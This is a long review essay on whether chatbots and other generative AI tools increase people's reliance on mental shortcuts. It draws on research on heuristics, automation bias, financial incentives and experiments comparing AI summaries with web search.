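# Do generative AI tools increase people's reliance on mental shortcuts?

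## What the question means and how it can be tested

Generative AI tools are programs, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, code or images in reply to a request in ordinary language. Students adopted them quickly. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a British survey in which 92% of undergraduates were using AI in 2025, up from 66% the year before. It also cites a Canadian survey in which 45% said their "first instinct" with a new assignment is to turn to AI instead of writing the first draft themselves.

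People avoided mental work long before generative AI. They guessed, copied from a neighbour, believed whoever sounded knowledgeable, or stopped at the first answer that looked right. It is unclear whether tools that search, summarise and answer on demand make people do this more, or only give them a new way to do it. The question is hard to settle partly because its terms are ambiguous. A shortcut can be a mistake or a sensible way to save effort, and what counts as "more" depends on who is being compared, how much is at stake and over what period.

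### Rules of thumb and the people who use them

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives an answer with little effort. The answer is often good but sometimes wrong. Effortful reasoning is slower and involves deliberately working through a problem or checking a result.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) made the errors famous. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds of "engineer" should have been more than five times as high in the first case, but both sets of readers gave essentially the same answers. They judged by resemblance to a stereotype and ignored the proportions. Even "Dick", whose sketch was written to say nothing about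 his profession, was given a 50% chance of being an engineer whatever the mix, although people who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly. Tversky and Kahneman thought such heuristics "quite useful" in general, but argued that the errors they cause are systematic. They noted that several severe errors persisted even when people were rewarded for correct answers.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that this picture is one-sided. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person can use the single most telling clue that separates them, such as only one having a team in the top football league, and ignore everything else. When data are scarce, a rule like this can predict new cases as well as a statistical method that weighs every clue, and sometimes better, because the statistical method also fits random quirks in a small sample. In his view, a heuristic is often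 the best use of limited time and information.

The two traditions disagree mostly about the standard for judging decisions. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's judgments with probability theory, while Gigerenzer compares a rule with the other methods a person could use in the time available. Both standards apply to AI. "Ask the chatbot and take its answer" is a heuristic, much like asking a well-informed friend, and it is a good one wherever the chatbot is usually right. So we can't work out how many bad decisions people made by counting the shortcuts they took.

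How hard people think also depends on their goals. Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, describe introducing the "cognitive miser" in 1984 as a person who saves mental capacity by relying on stereotypes and other shortcuts. In one of their early studies, observers watched the same two-person conversation from different seats and credited more influence to whichever speaker they were facing. Later work replaced the miser with the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts or thinks carefully depending on the goal. For example, a shopper judges a cashier only by age and sex until learning that the cashier is a friend of a friend, then looks more closely. The difference matters for AI because misers would let an effortless tool think for them almost regardless of the stakes, whereas tacticians would
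 delegate the judgments that matter less to them and think through the others themselves.

People also differ in how much they enjoy and seek out effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire on need for cognition. The measure is reliable for a questionnaire, but it is less closely related to behavior than its name suggests. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) compared it with three laboratory tasks in six studies with 663 participants. One task recorded how much money people would give up to avoid a hard memory exercise, another how often they avoided the more demanding of two options, and the last how well they did on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The three tasks did not correlate with each other, so someone who avoids effort on one may well not avoid it on another. Need for cognition correlated with the money task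 and the puzzles at about 0.17, or roughly 3% of the variation between people.

Much writing about AI and thinking draws on dual-process theory, which divides thought into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, reflective kind, often called "System 1" and "System 2". Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a narrow version of the theory. Type 1 processes run automatically and supply a default answer without needing working memory, the small mental store that holds what a person is thinking about. Type 2 reasoning needs working memory, can handle hypotheticals, and may replace the default answer. Evans and Stanovich have dropped the "System" labels, which wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. They also reject the popular belief that fast thinking always causes bias and slow thinking always corrects it.

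Critics want dual-process theorists to concede more than that. Gigerenzer called such theories a "backwards development from precise theories to surrogates", and *Only One?* (2013), a reply to Evans and Stanovich, objects that their revised model looks much like the single-process account they oppose. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) challenges a different assumption, that intuition cannot reach some answers. For example, when offered a prize for drawing a red marble, many people prefer a tray with 9 red marbles among 100 to a tray with 1 red among 10, though the small tray has better odds. The textbook explanation is that only slow deliberation takes the ratio into account. De Neys reviews the experiments and finds no solid grounds for claiming that only deliberation can do this.

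In studies of AI use, how quickly people answer is poor evidence of whether they took a mental shortcut or thought the question through. Whether they opened the source or repeated a wrong answer is better evidence.

Some narrower terms describe what people do with a tool. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a note on the 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, gives everyday examples such as keeping appointments in a phone or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Answer offloading means asking a tool for the complete solution when a hint or an explanation was also available. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed"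 sign. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, contrasts offloading with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

### What a chatbot makes easy

An affordance is something that a tool's design makes easy to do. A chatbot makes it easy to get a fluent, confidently worded answer to almost any question within seconds, at little or no cost. The user receives one finished answer instead of several sources.

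Older tools offered part of this. A calculator is just as quick and easy to use and gives a single result, but it only does arithmetic, and the user must first work out what to calculate. A navigation system takes over a whole task, but only that one. A classic search engine covered nearly every topic but returned a list of pages, which the reader had to choose from, read and reconcile where they disagreed. A well-read friend could do all of this, but slowly and with limited patience.

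Kelly and Burkell argue that generative AI differs from earlier tools in the kind of work people can hand over to it. Calculators took over a routine step in a larger problem and left the rest to the student. Generative AI can do that too, and they accept that it may be reasonable for students to let it proofread an essay, losing some spelling practice but gaining time to work on the argument. But it can also write the essay, and writing the essay was the exercise in critical and creative thinking. Their argument is about the purpose of practice, and they do not present it as a measured effect.

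In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could use fact-checking tools, and 87% used at least one. They still agreed more often with a warmly worded chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. Some participants checked a chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot.

A single finished answer also takes more effort to check, because the reader has to look for disagreements that would be noticeable in three sources read side by side. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientific programming, cites earlier experiments in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check, and others in which people overestimated what language models know. It also cites evidence that users relied on an AI's answer less blindly when they had to engage with the task before seeing it, though this took more effort.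 "Access to AI" is therefore not one fixed treatment, since designers can change a tool's affordances. A chatbot that gives hints and holds back the solution is a different tool from one that provides the solution, even if both use the same model.

### Two views, and an experiment that could separate them

On the amplification view, these features of the tools make people take more shortcuts than they otherwise would under the same incentives. On the incentives view, people took shortcuts before the tools existed, and how often they do so depends mainly on what they gain by being right or lose by being wrong. If this view is correct, a student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot would have copied from a classmate twenty years ago, and would do the reading today if an oral exam followed.

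Suppose a researcher holds the stakes fixed and gives a chatbot to a random half of the participants. If the amplification view is right, that half will take more shortcuts than the other half. If the incentives view is right, they will take about as many, but with unchecked AI answers in place of guesses. If the researcher then raises the stakes, chatbot users should become about as careful as everyone else under the incentives view, while much of the gap in shortcuts between the groups should remain under the amplification view.

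Incentives clearly affect how much people rely on AI. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated reliance on an AI aid as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, and found that people followed wrong advice less when they could earn a bonus for getting the task right. They also found that harder-to-follow explanations increased overreliance. This second result fits the amplification view fairly well, because the aid changed while the reward did not. A single study can support both views because they differ on how much each influence matters and whether one can cancel the other.

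This is why the most informative design varies chatbot access and stakes together. The figures below are invented. They show the share of questions on which people use any shortcut, whether a guess, a copied answer or an unchecked AI reply. The no-chatbot group is the same in every row.

| Possible result | No chatbot, low stakes | No chatbot, high stakes | Chatbot, low stakes | Chatbot, high stakes |
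|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the form of the shortcut changes | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| The chatbot adds shortcuts at any stakes | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| The chatbot adds shortcuts only when little is at stake | 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Higher stakes barely help chatbot users | 40% | 20% | 60% | 55% |

An interaction between access and stakes means that the effect of higher stakes depends on whether people have the tool. Without the chatbot, higher stakes reduce shortcut use by 20 percentage points in every row. If they reduce it by 40 points among chatbot users (from 60% to 20%), the chatbot no longer adds shortcuts when stakes are high. That result would mostly support the incentives view, although the chatbot still added shortcuts at low stakes, and most everyday questions are low-stakes. If higher stakes reduce shortcut use among chatbot users by only 5 points (from 60% to 55%),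 the tool has weakened the incentive's effect, which is about the strongest evidence for amplification that this type of experiment could provide.

A fall from 60% to 40% with the chatbot is harder to interpret. In percentage points, it equals the fall from 40% to 20% without the chatbot, so there is no interaction. In proportion, it is smaller, because higher stakes cut the use of shortcuts by a third with the chatbot and by half without it. Whether a modest interaction appears can depend on the scale, so I would put weight only on interactions large enough to appear on both scales.

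### Three meanings of "amplify"

The simplest interpretation is that people take more shortcuts while the tool is available. To show this, researchers need a comparison group without the tool and a measure of shortcuts that works for both groups. Counting correct answers doesn't work, because a person can copy a right answer from a chatbot without thinking the problem through. The revealing cases are those where the chatbot is wrong.

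"Amplify" can also mean a larger increase among people who were already prone to shortcuts. An average effect can't show this, so researchers have to measure people's disposition before anyone gets the tool. Need-for-cognition scores track actual effort loosely, so a null result may only mean that the questionnaire sorted people badly. The increase also has a ceiling, since a student who already guesses on 90% of the questions can rise by only 10 percentage points, while a diligent student can rise by far more. A chatbot could therefore narrow the difference between careless and careful people by making the careful ones careless. Reliance on shortcuts would then increase overall, but the increase would be smaller among the people who were already prone to them.

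The most worrying interpretation of the question is that the tools have a carry-over effect, a change in effort or skill that remains after people stop using them. Testing for this requires comparing people who have lost access to the tool with people who never had it. A drop from someone's own assisted score doesn't show a carry-over effect, since anyone does worse after losing help. A carry-over effect could also have two causes that call for different remedies. A student may not have practiced enough to learn the method, or may know the method but have lost the habit of persisting.

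Evidence of increased reliance in one of these senses does not establish it in another. For example, people might stop checking information while they use a chatbot but start again as soon as they close it.

### When a check is worth the trouble

All of this still leaves open whether an unchecked answer is a mistake. A check takes time, so it pays only if the errors it catches are worth more than that time:

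(1 − q) × d × L > c

Here q is the probability that a person thinks the answer is correct, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a person $0.20, a check catches half of all errors, and she values her time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. If she believes the tool is right 90% of the time, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.20, which is one cent, or 3 seconds of her time. If she believes it is right half the time, a check is worth five cents, or 15 seconds. Few people can verify an answer in 3 seconds. An experimental participant who accepts a fairly reliable chatbot's answers to 20-cent questions may therefore be using her time sensibly, and her failure to check does not prove that she is irrational.

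The rule assumes that a caught error takes no effort to repair, and it leaves out what people learn by checking, which in a classroom may be the main purpose. It is still useful because it can represent each part of the dispute. Higher stakes raise L. Confident wording can raise q without changing the tool's actual accuracy. An answer without sources raises c and probably lowers d. A tool's design can therefore lead a rational person to check less, so the amplification view could be true even if everyone behaves rationally.

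When people do go wrong, they are probably misjudging q. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and so costs a little over three cents. Someone who believes the tool is 90% accurate will skip the check, because she thinks it is worth only one cent. If the tool is right only half the time, the check was worth five cents, and she loses almost two cents on every question. She may also not find out that she is losing money. In the simulated population of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it, and only those who verify learn the truth about the AI. The rest get a vaguer, overly optimistic impression. This is an assumption of the model, but I find it a natural one, because an unchecked wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

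In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out the same trade-off for office work, where a worker also decides how long to check. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with it later takes 600 if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). The best policy is to check for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain errors, and for less than a minute when 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of finished documents still contain an error. So when people check tools less as the tools improve, that decline alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

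Over-trust wastes more time. A worker who believes 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% actually are will appear about 12 minutes faster per task, but will lose 33.5 minutes per task in total once someone has fixed the extra errors.

However, over-trust and low stakes can lead to the same behavior. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants used an AI model on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. The consultants finished faster than colleagues without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen that the result mattered little and checked it less carefully. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations, but that an experiment could distinguish them by varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate.

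Even then, it helps to ask people how accurate they think the tool is. If someone believes it is 99% accurate, checking the answer to a 20-cent question is worth 0.3 seconds of her time. If the stakes rise tenfold, checking is worth 3 seconds. That is still too little time to check, so she will go on accepting the answers, and an experimenter who recorded only her clicks might conclude that money makes no difference to her.

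## Search engines, calculators and autopilots: shortcuts before chatbots

Research on search engines, calculators and cockpit computers leaves little doubt that people handed mental work to machines long before they had chatbots. It gives less support to the view that this habit depends on incentives. In the two best-known experiments, people's behavior changed when only the tool changed and the rewards stayed the same.

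### Remembering where to look

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what people remember when they expect to be able to look information up again. In one, people read trivia statements and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved remembered fewer of them. When the computer filed statements in named folders, people remembered the folders better than the statements.

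None of this involved the internet. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that people might have done the same with a notebook or a friend. Forgetting what is safely written down is a sensible form of cognitive offloading, and it causes problems only if the record is lost or wrong.

The experiment that later failed to replicate tested a different claim, that being stumped makes people think of computers. Participants answered 16 easy or 16 hard questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then identified the color of words on a screen while remembering a six-digit number. After hard questions, they were slower on words like "Google" than on unrelated words, as if the computer words had caught their attention. In 2018, a project that repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* found no such slowing. The Center for Open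 Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) lists the experiment among eight that failed to replicate and reports that effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size.

Sparrow objected that the replication had shown the six-digit number once per block instead of before every word, had repeated words, and had kept computer terms from 2006. The replicators had asked the original team for materials and received none. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed these objections with new German words, pretested and shown once each. After hard questions, his participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to the others. The data were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

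Neither replication repeated the memory experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole 2011 paper as history rather than evidence, which these two failures alone don't justify. Later work only loosely supports the memory findings, though. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect, weaker among people who already knew more. That average is a poor measure of what people remember, because the analysis combined memory tests with brain measurements and questionnaires about confidence, and individual effects ranged from −0.85 to an implausible 4.38 standard deviations.

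### A cockpit aid that was usually right

Search engines take over storing and finding facts, while cockpit aids take over something closer to judgment, because they detect problems and recommend responses. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe the danger that people will use an aid's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking".

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right, and warned the students with the aid that the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong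 prompt six times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on their screen. The first result is stronger evidence for amplification because it has a comparison group working for the same reward. The second has no comparison group because students without the aid received no prompts.

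Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives fuller figures that make the students' reliance on the aid seem more reasonable. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it responded correctly to 83, and those without it to only 72. Students with the aid lost about six events through its failures but gained about eleven through its help, so they did better overall, with 89 correct responses against 84. Relying on the aid was a good rule of thumb if every event matters equally, but a terrible one if a wrong prompt leads a pilot to shut down a healthy engine.

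On average, the students thought the aid caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so overestimating its accuracy can't explain the group's errors. Students who thought it missed more events made fewer errors themselves. That could be because distrust made them check, or because checking let them see the misses. It is also unclear whether students with the aid were saving effort, since they reported trying just as hard as those without it and followed the moving target no better.

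Professional pilots did no better in one test than the students flying for course credit, who may have had too little reason to care. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. Afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The simulation posed no physical danger, but the pilots had trained for years to take such decisions seriously.

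Experiments on accountability give the incentives view only limited support. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers student and pilot samples, reports the same link between felt accountability and checking. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case holding someone accountable won't make them check more.

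Skitka's team tried other remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member did not help, nor did telling students to verify every prompt or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Students taught about the errors that others make with such aids followed fewer of the six wrong prompts, 2.6 on average compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

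### Tools that did little harm

Calculators are the usual counterexample. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of classroom research, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) on 79 studies and by Ellington (2003) on 54, which found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Carry-over effects, however, only show up in tests without the tool. Hembree and Dessart found better paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold average students back. Ellington found clear gains when students could also use calculators in the test, but mixed results and no overall harm when they couldn't.

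A calculator takes over only the arithmetic, and in Hembree and Dessart's studies students used it alongside traditional instruction, so they kept practicing the skill it could replace. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so accepting an answer unchecked is a shortcut that rarely causes errors unless the student has typed in the wrong number. The simulator's aid, by contrast, failed on 12 of 100 events.

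The broadest evidence against a general decline comes from Benge and Scullin (2025), who combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. Margondai and colleagues report that people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is hard to reconcile with predictions of "digital dementia", but it is weak evidence that offloading is harmless. People whose memory is starting to fail may give up on new devices, which would produce the same pattern. "Technology use" also includes activities that require much thought, such as learning to operate a new phone.

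Other older tools have been linked to a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years. In another, on pilots and cockpit automation, manual flying skills stayed largely intact, but skill at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next got worse. Practice may explain these results, since drivers who follow the navigation system stop planning routes and pilots who monitor automation seldom have to diagnose anything, whereas the schoolchildren kept doing sums.

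Margondai and colleagues suspect, much as Kelly and Burkell do, that generative AI may do more harm than earlier tools because it can also take over composition. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support. Cockpit aids complicate it because they were already recommending decisions in the 1990s. A chatbot that sometimes answers questions wrongly is more like the simulator's aid than a pocket calculator, and of the tools discussed here, the evidence of harm is clearest for that aid.

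### What more money changes

None of these experiments varied what people stood to gain. Economists have often done so in experiments without computer aids, usually to test whether people reason better when they are paid to. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared unpaid, modestly paid and better-paid participants. The most common result was no change in average performance.

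Pay helped most on tasks where trying harder directly improves results. In one study, people tried to recall 28 controls that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned 10 cents per item and could win a bonus recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. Money made little difference on tasks that were already easy or too hard to solve by trying.

Paying people for accuracy sometimes made them less accurate. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants predicted which students had won honors, with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment, and got 63% right. They probably put in more effort, which made them less accurate. Paying people to be accurate therefore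 won't necessarily improve their use of AI, because it may also lead them to override a tool that is more accurate than they are.

Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern by comparing thinking to production. Effort is the labor, and know-how is the capital, meaning the facts, methods and rules of thumb a person brings to a problem. Payment can increase effort within an hour, but it can't provide a method the person never learned. Their review was informal, and they warn that small studies may have missed real effects. Most of the payments were also modest, so a defender of the incentives view could still argue that they were too small.

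Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered much larger bonuses in *Cognitive Biases*. They tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget buys more. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of another type, one of which was chosen at random to carry a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment, and $130 in others, more than the median student's monthly income.

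The questions were classics of the research that Tversky and Kahneman began:

- A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much is the ball? (Many people answer 10. The correct answer is 5.)
- One woman in a hundred has breast cancer. A test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? (About 8%.)
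- Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Which should you turn over to test the claim that every even card is green on the back? (The 8 and the brown one.)

The last two also had everyday versions. One used counts of women instead of percentages, and the other used drinkers' ages in a bar instead of cards.

| Task | Average time, $1.30 bonus | Average time, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
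|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 157 s | 213 s | 38% | 48% |
| Medical test, abstract version | 303 s | 445 s | 11% | 8% |
| Medical test, everyday version | 369 s | 560 s | 25% | 33% |
| Card choice, abstract version | 175 s | 227 s | 19% | 14% |
| Card choice, everyday version | 106 s | 135 s | 59% | 62% |

When the stakes were a hundred times higher, people spent about 40% longer on each question. They got significantly more answers right only on the first kind of puzzle, and they still got about half of those wrong.

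Another task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students generated a number near 20 or near 80 from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. A high starting number raised their estimates by about 30, whichever bonus they were offered.

The researchers also asked 68 people trained in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected the very large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the ordinary one. They were too optimistic on every task.

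The null results are firmer for the abstract versions, where the data rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points, than for the everyday versions, where gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible. Money may therefore help somewhat when a problem looks familiar. It probably helped with the bat and ball because the tempting answer is easy to check. A 10-shilling ball means a 110-shilling bat, and a total of 120. The medical question has no such easy check, so someone who doesn't know how to combine the two rates can spend nine minutes on it and still have no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

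### Effort, errors and the reply about real life

These results partly support a pure incentives view, in which how hard people try depends on what is at stake. People did try harder when more was at stake, and a wrong answer after nine minutes of honest work isn't really a shortcut. But the response was small for such an enormous reward, and the view's prediction that people will reason well once it matters enough failed on most of the tasks. It held up best on tasks where a few seconds of checking could expose the error.

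Experiments that raise the stakes for chatbot users therefore need a comparison group without the tool, because higher stakes may barely reduce that group's errors either. The evidence from Nairobi is also a reason to expect that paying chatbot users for accuracy will work better when they can easily check an answer than when checking requires knowledge they lack.

Defenders of the incentives view can reply that a laboratory bonus poorly reproduces what keeps people careful in ordinary life. A bookkeeper who makes a mistake hears about it, has to explain it to a client, and does similar accounts again next month. Camerer and Hogarth largely agree. They think laboratory studies capture only the short run, when know-how is fixed, and may understate the effect of incentives when people have time to practice, take a class or ask for advice. They expect pay and feedback to reinforce each other,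 since a reward is of little use to someone who can't tell which of their decisions were good. In one analysis of auction experiments that they cite, a single session of experience made bids more consistent by about as much as a twentyfold increase in pay.

The reply is good but has limits. Camerer and Hogarth themselves cite nearly a hundred field studies, in areas such as medicine, law and graduate admissions, in which simple formulas predicted better than experienced experts who had careers and reputations at stake and made the same kind of decision repeatedly. Enke and colleagues also cite research that found systematic biases among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Repetition seems to help mainly when people find out promptly and clearly that they were wrong.

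Broadening "incentives" to include feedback and practice also changes the theory, because feedback gives people information and practice builds skill. If people take fewer shortcuts after getting both, it would be misleading to credit the reward alone. A tool can also affect how much feedback people get. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that drifted into the red returned to normal after ten seconds even if nobody had pressed the button, so a student who waited for the aid's alert before looking up would find every gauge reading normal.

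## Reading search results or reading an AI summary

The Nairobi experiment varied the reward and kept the questions the same. Experiments on search keep both the question and the reward the same for everyone, but give some people a list of links and others a finished answer. Because both groups have a computer to help them, a difference between them suggests what the finished answer adds to ordinary search.

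*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which university students researched whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Students who used ChatGPT found the task less demanding than those who used a search engine, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. However, the two tools may have shown students different information, so the weaker reasons could reflect thinner material rather than less thought.

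### The same facts on one page or six

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people researched an everyday topic with a chatbot or with Google, then wrote advice about it for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people spent as long as they liked researching how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time searching, reported less effort, and wrote shorter advice with fewer facts.

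The second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same seven gardening tips and let them type only one query. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *Research Reveals Using AI Results In Weaker Understanding, Less Original Insights* (Low, 2025), one version presented the tips in a single AI-style summary, and the other spread them over six mock webpages like those a Google search might find. People who read the six pages still engaged more deeply and wrote more thoughtful and original advice.

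*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, in which everyone used Google. Half read ordinary results about leading a healthier life and half read Google's AI Overview, the summary above the links, and the difference appeared again. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) adds that independent readers who didn't know which tool a writer had used found the advice based on AI answers less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to adopt it.

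So poorer information can't explain the whole difference, but the second experiment leaves at least two other explanations open. Six pages take longer to read than one, so the people who read six spent more time with each tip. People may also make less effort when they think an AI wrote the text. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs similar studies, thinks people assume the system is smarter than they are, "so they stop trying". An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same summary and telling only half that it came from an AI.

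It is also unclear how much less the chatbot users learned. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, the opinions of human judges, and software that analyzes text, none of which tests what a person knows. Someone who has just read a compact summary may follow its example and write compact advice. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they lost no money by stopping early.

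Both groups had the same reward, so the result is good evidence that the tool increases reliance on mental shortcuts while people have it. It doesn't show whether the difference would persist with higher stakes. Later experiments got the same result with topics of high personal relevance. This counts somewhat against the idea that chatbot users stop early only when they don't care, though caring about a topic is different from losing money or a grade for getting it wrong.

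Less effort is not necessarily a mistake. Melumad recommends chatbots for quick factual questions, and her warning is for people who want deep knowledge they can apply elsewhere.

Adding sources to the summary did little to change how people read it. In one of the experiments, roughly 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links with its answers, and only about a quarter clicked any. The ChatGPT users still came away with shallower knowledge than people who used Google. Melumad's explanation is that once people had a summary, they had no motivation to dig deeper. Under the checking rule from the first section, a link makes checking easier, but a reader who is already confident in the answer will still see little to gain from checking.

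*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared people who made decisions using chatbot-style search with people who used ordinary search. When the AI was right, both groups were about equally accurate. When it was wrong, its users relied on it too much. A second experiment added color-coded highlighting to show uncertainty, and users caught more of the errors with no effect on the other outcomes. Unlike a row of links, highlighting gives people a reason to doubt a particular claim. The over-reliance therefore came partly from how the tool presented its answers.

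### Eight days of learning about nutrition

In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) tested people's knowledge directly. They randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google Search, and had the Google users add "-ai" to every query to remove the AI summary. Each morning for eight days, participants received a subtopic, such as eating healthily while traveling, and spent at least ten minutes on it. Later in the day, they wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. In the final test, they answered factual questions, interpreted a nutrition label, compared two meal plans and created their own three-day plan.

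Google users scored 12.86 on average and ChatGPT users 11.62. The paper's abstract describes this as a worse learning outcome for ChatGPT users, but the difference is not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. The results are compatible with anything from ChatGPT users scoring almost half a point higher on average to Google users scoring nearly three points higher.

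Because many people dropped out, the two groups that finished were also no longer random halves of the participants. Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study. Of the Google finishers, 76% had a college, university or graduate education, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT finishers. The two groups did about equally well on three questions before the study began, but that is too few to rule out other differences in how well they learn or take tests.

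Google users did much better than ChatGPT users on two of the nine multiple-choice questions that Mittal and colleagues compared. On a question about a nutrition label, 95% of Google users answered correctly, compared with 57% of ChatGPT users, although the groups had been almost level on it beforehand. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, the figures were 57% and 21%. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for nine tests.

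The diaries offer a plausible explanation for both results. ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real nutrition label and that the chatbot assumed everyone eats meat. Some of them made the effort to find labels in their own kitchens. The ChatGPT users may have done worse because of what the tool showed them, with laziness playing little part.

The diaries show larger differences in how people searched:

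| What the entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away a ready-made product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Following up on their own initiative | 37% | 28% |
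| Ending satisfied | 88% | 89% |

Each person wrote several entries, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating these counts as measurements. People may also have checked things without mentioning it, but such omissions are unlikely to explain why checking against another source appeared in 27 Google entries and only three ChatGPT entries. Both groups had to spend the same minimum time on the task, so a wish to finish sooner doesn't explain the difference well either.

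Some of the differences follow almost automatically from the design, because a single answer gives the reader no websites to choose between. People who would have compared sources if they were shown several might not think to look for them.

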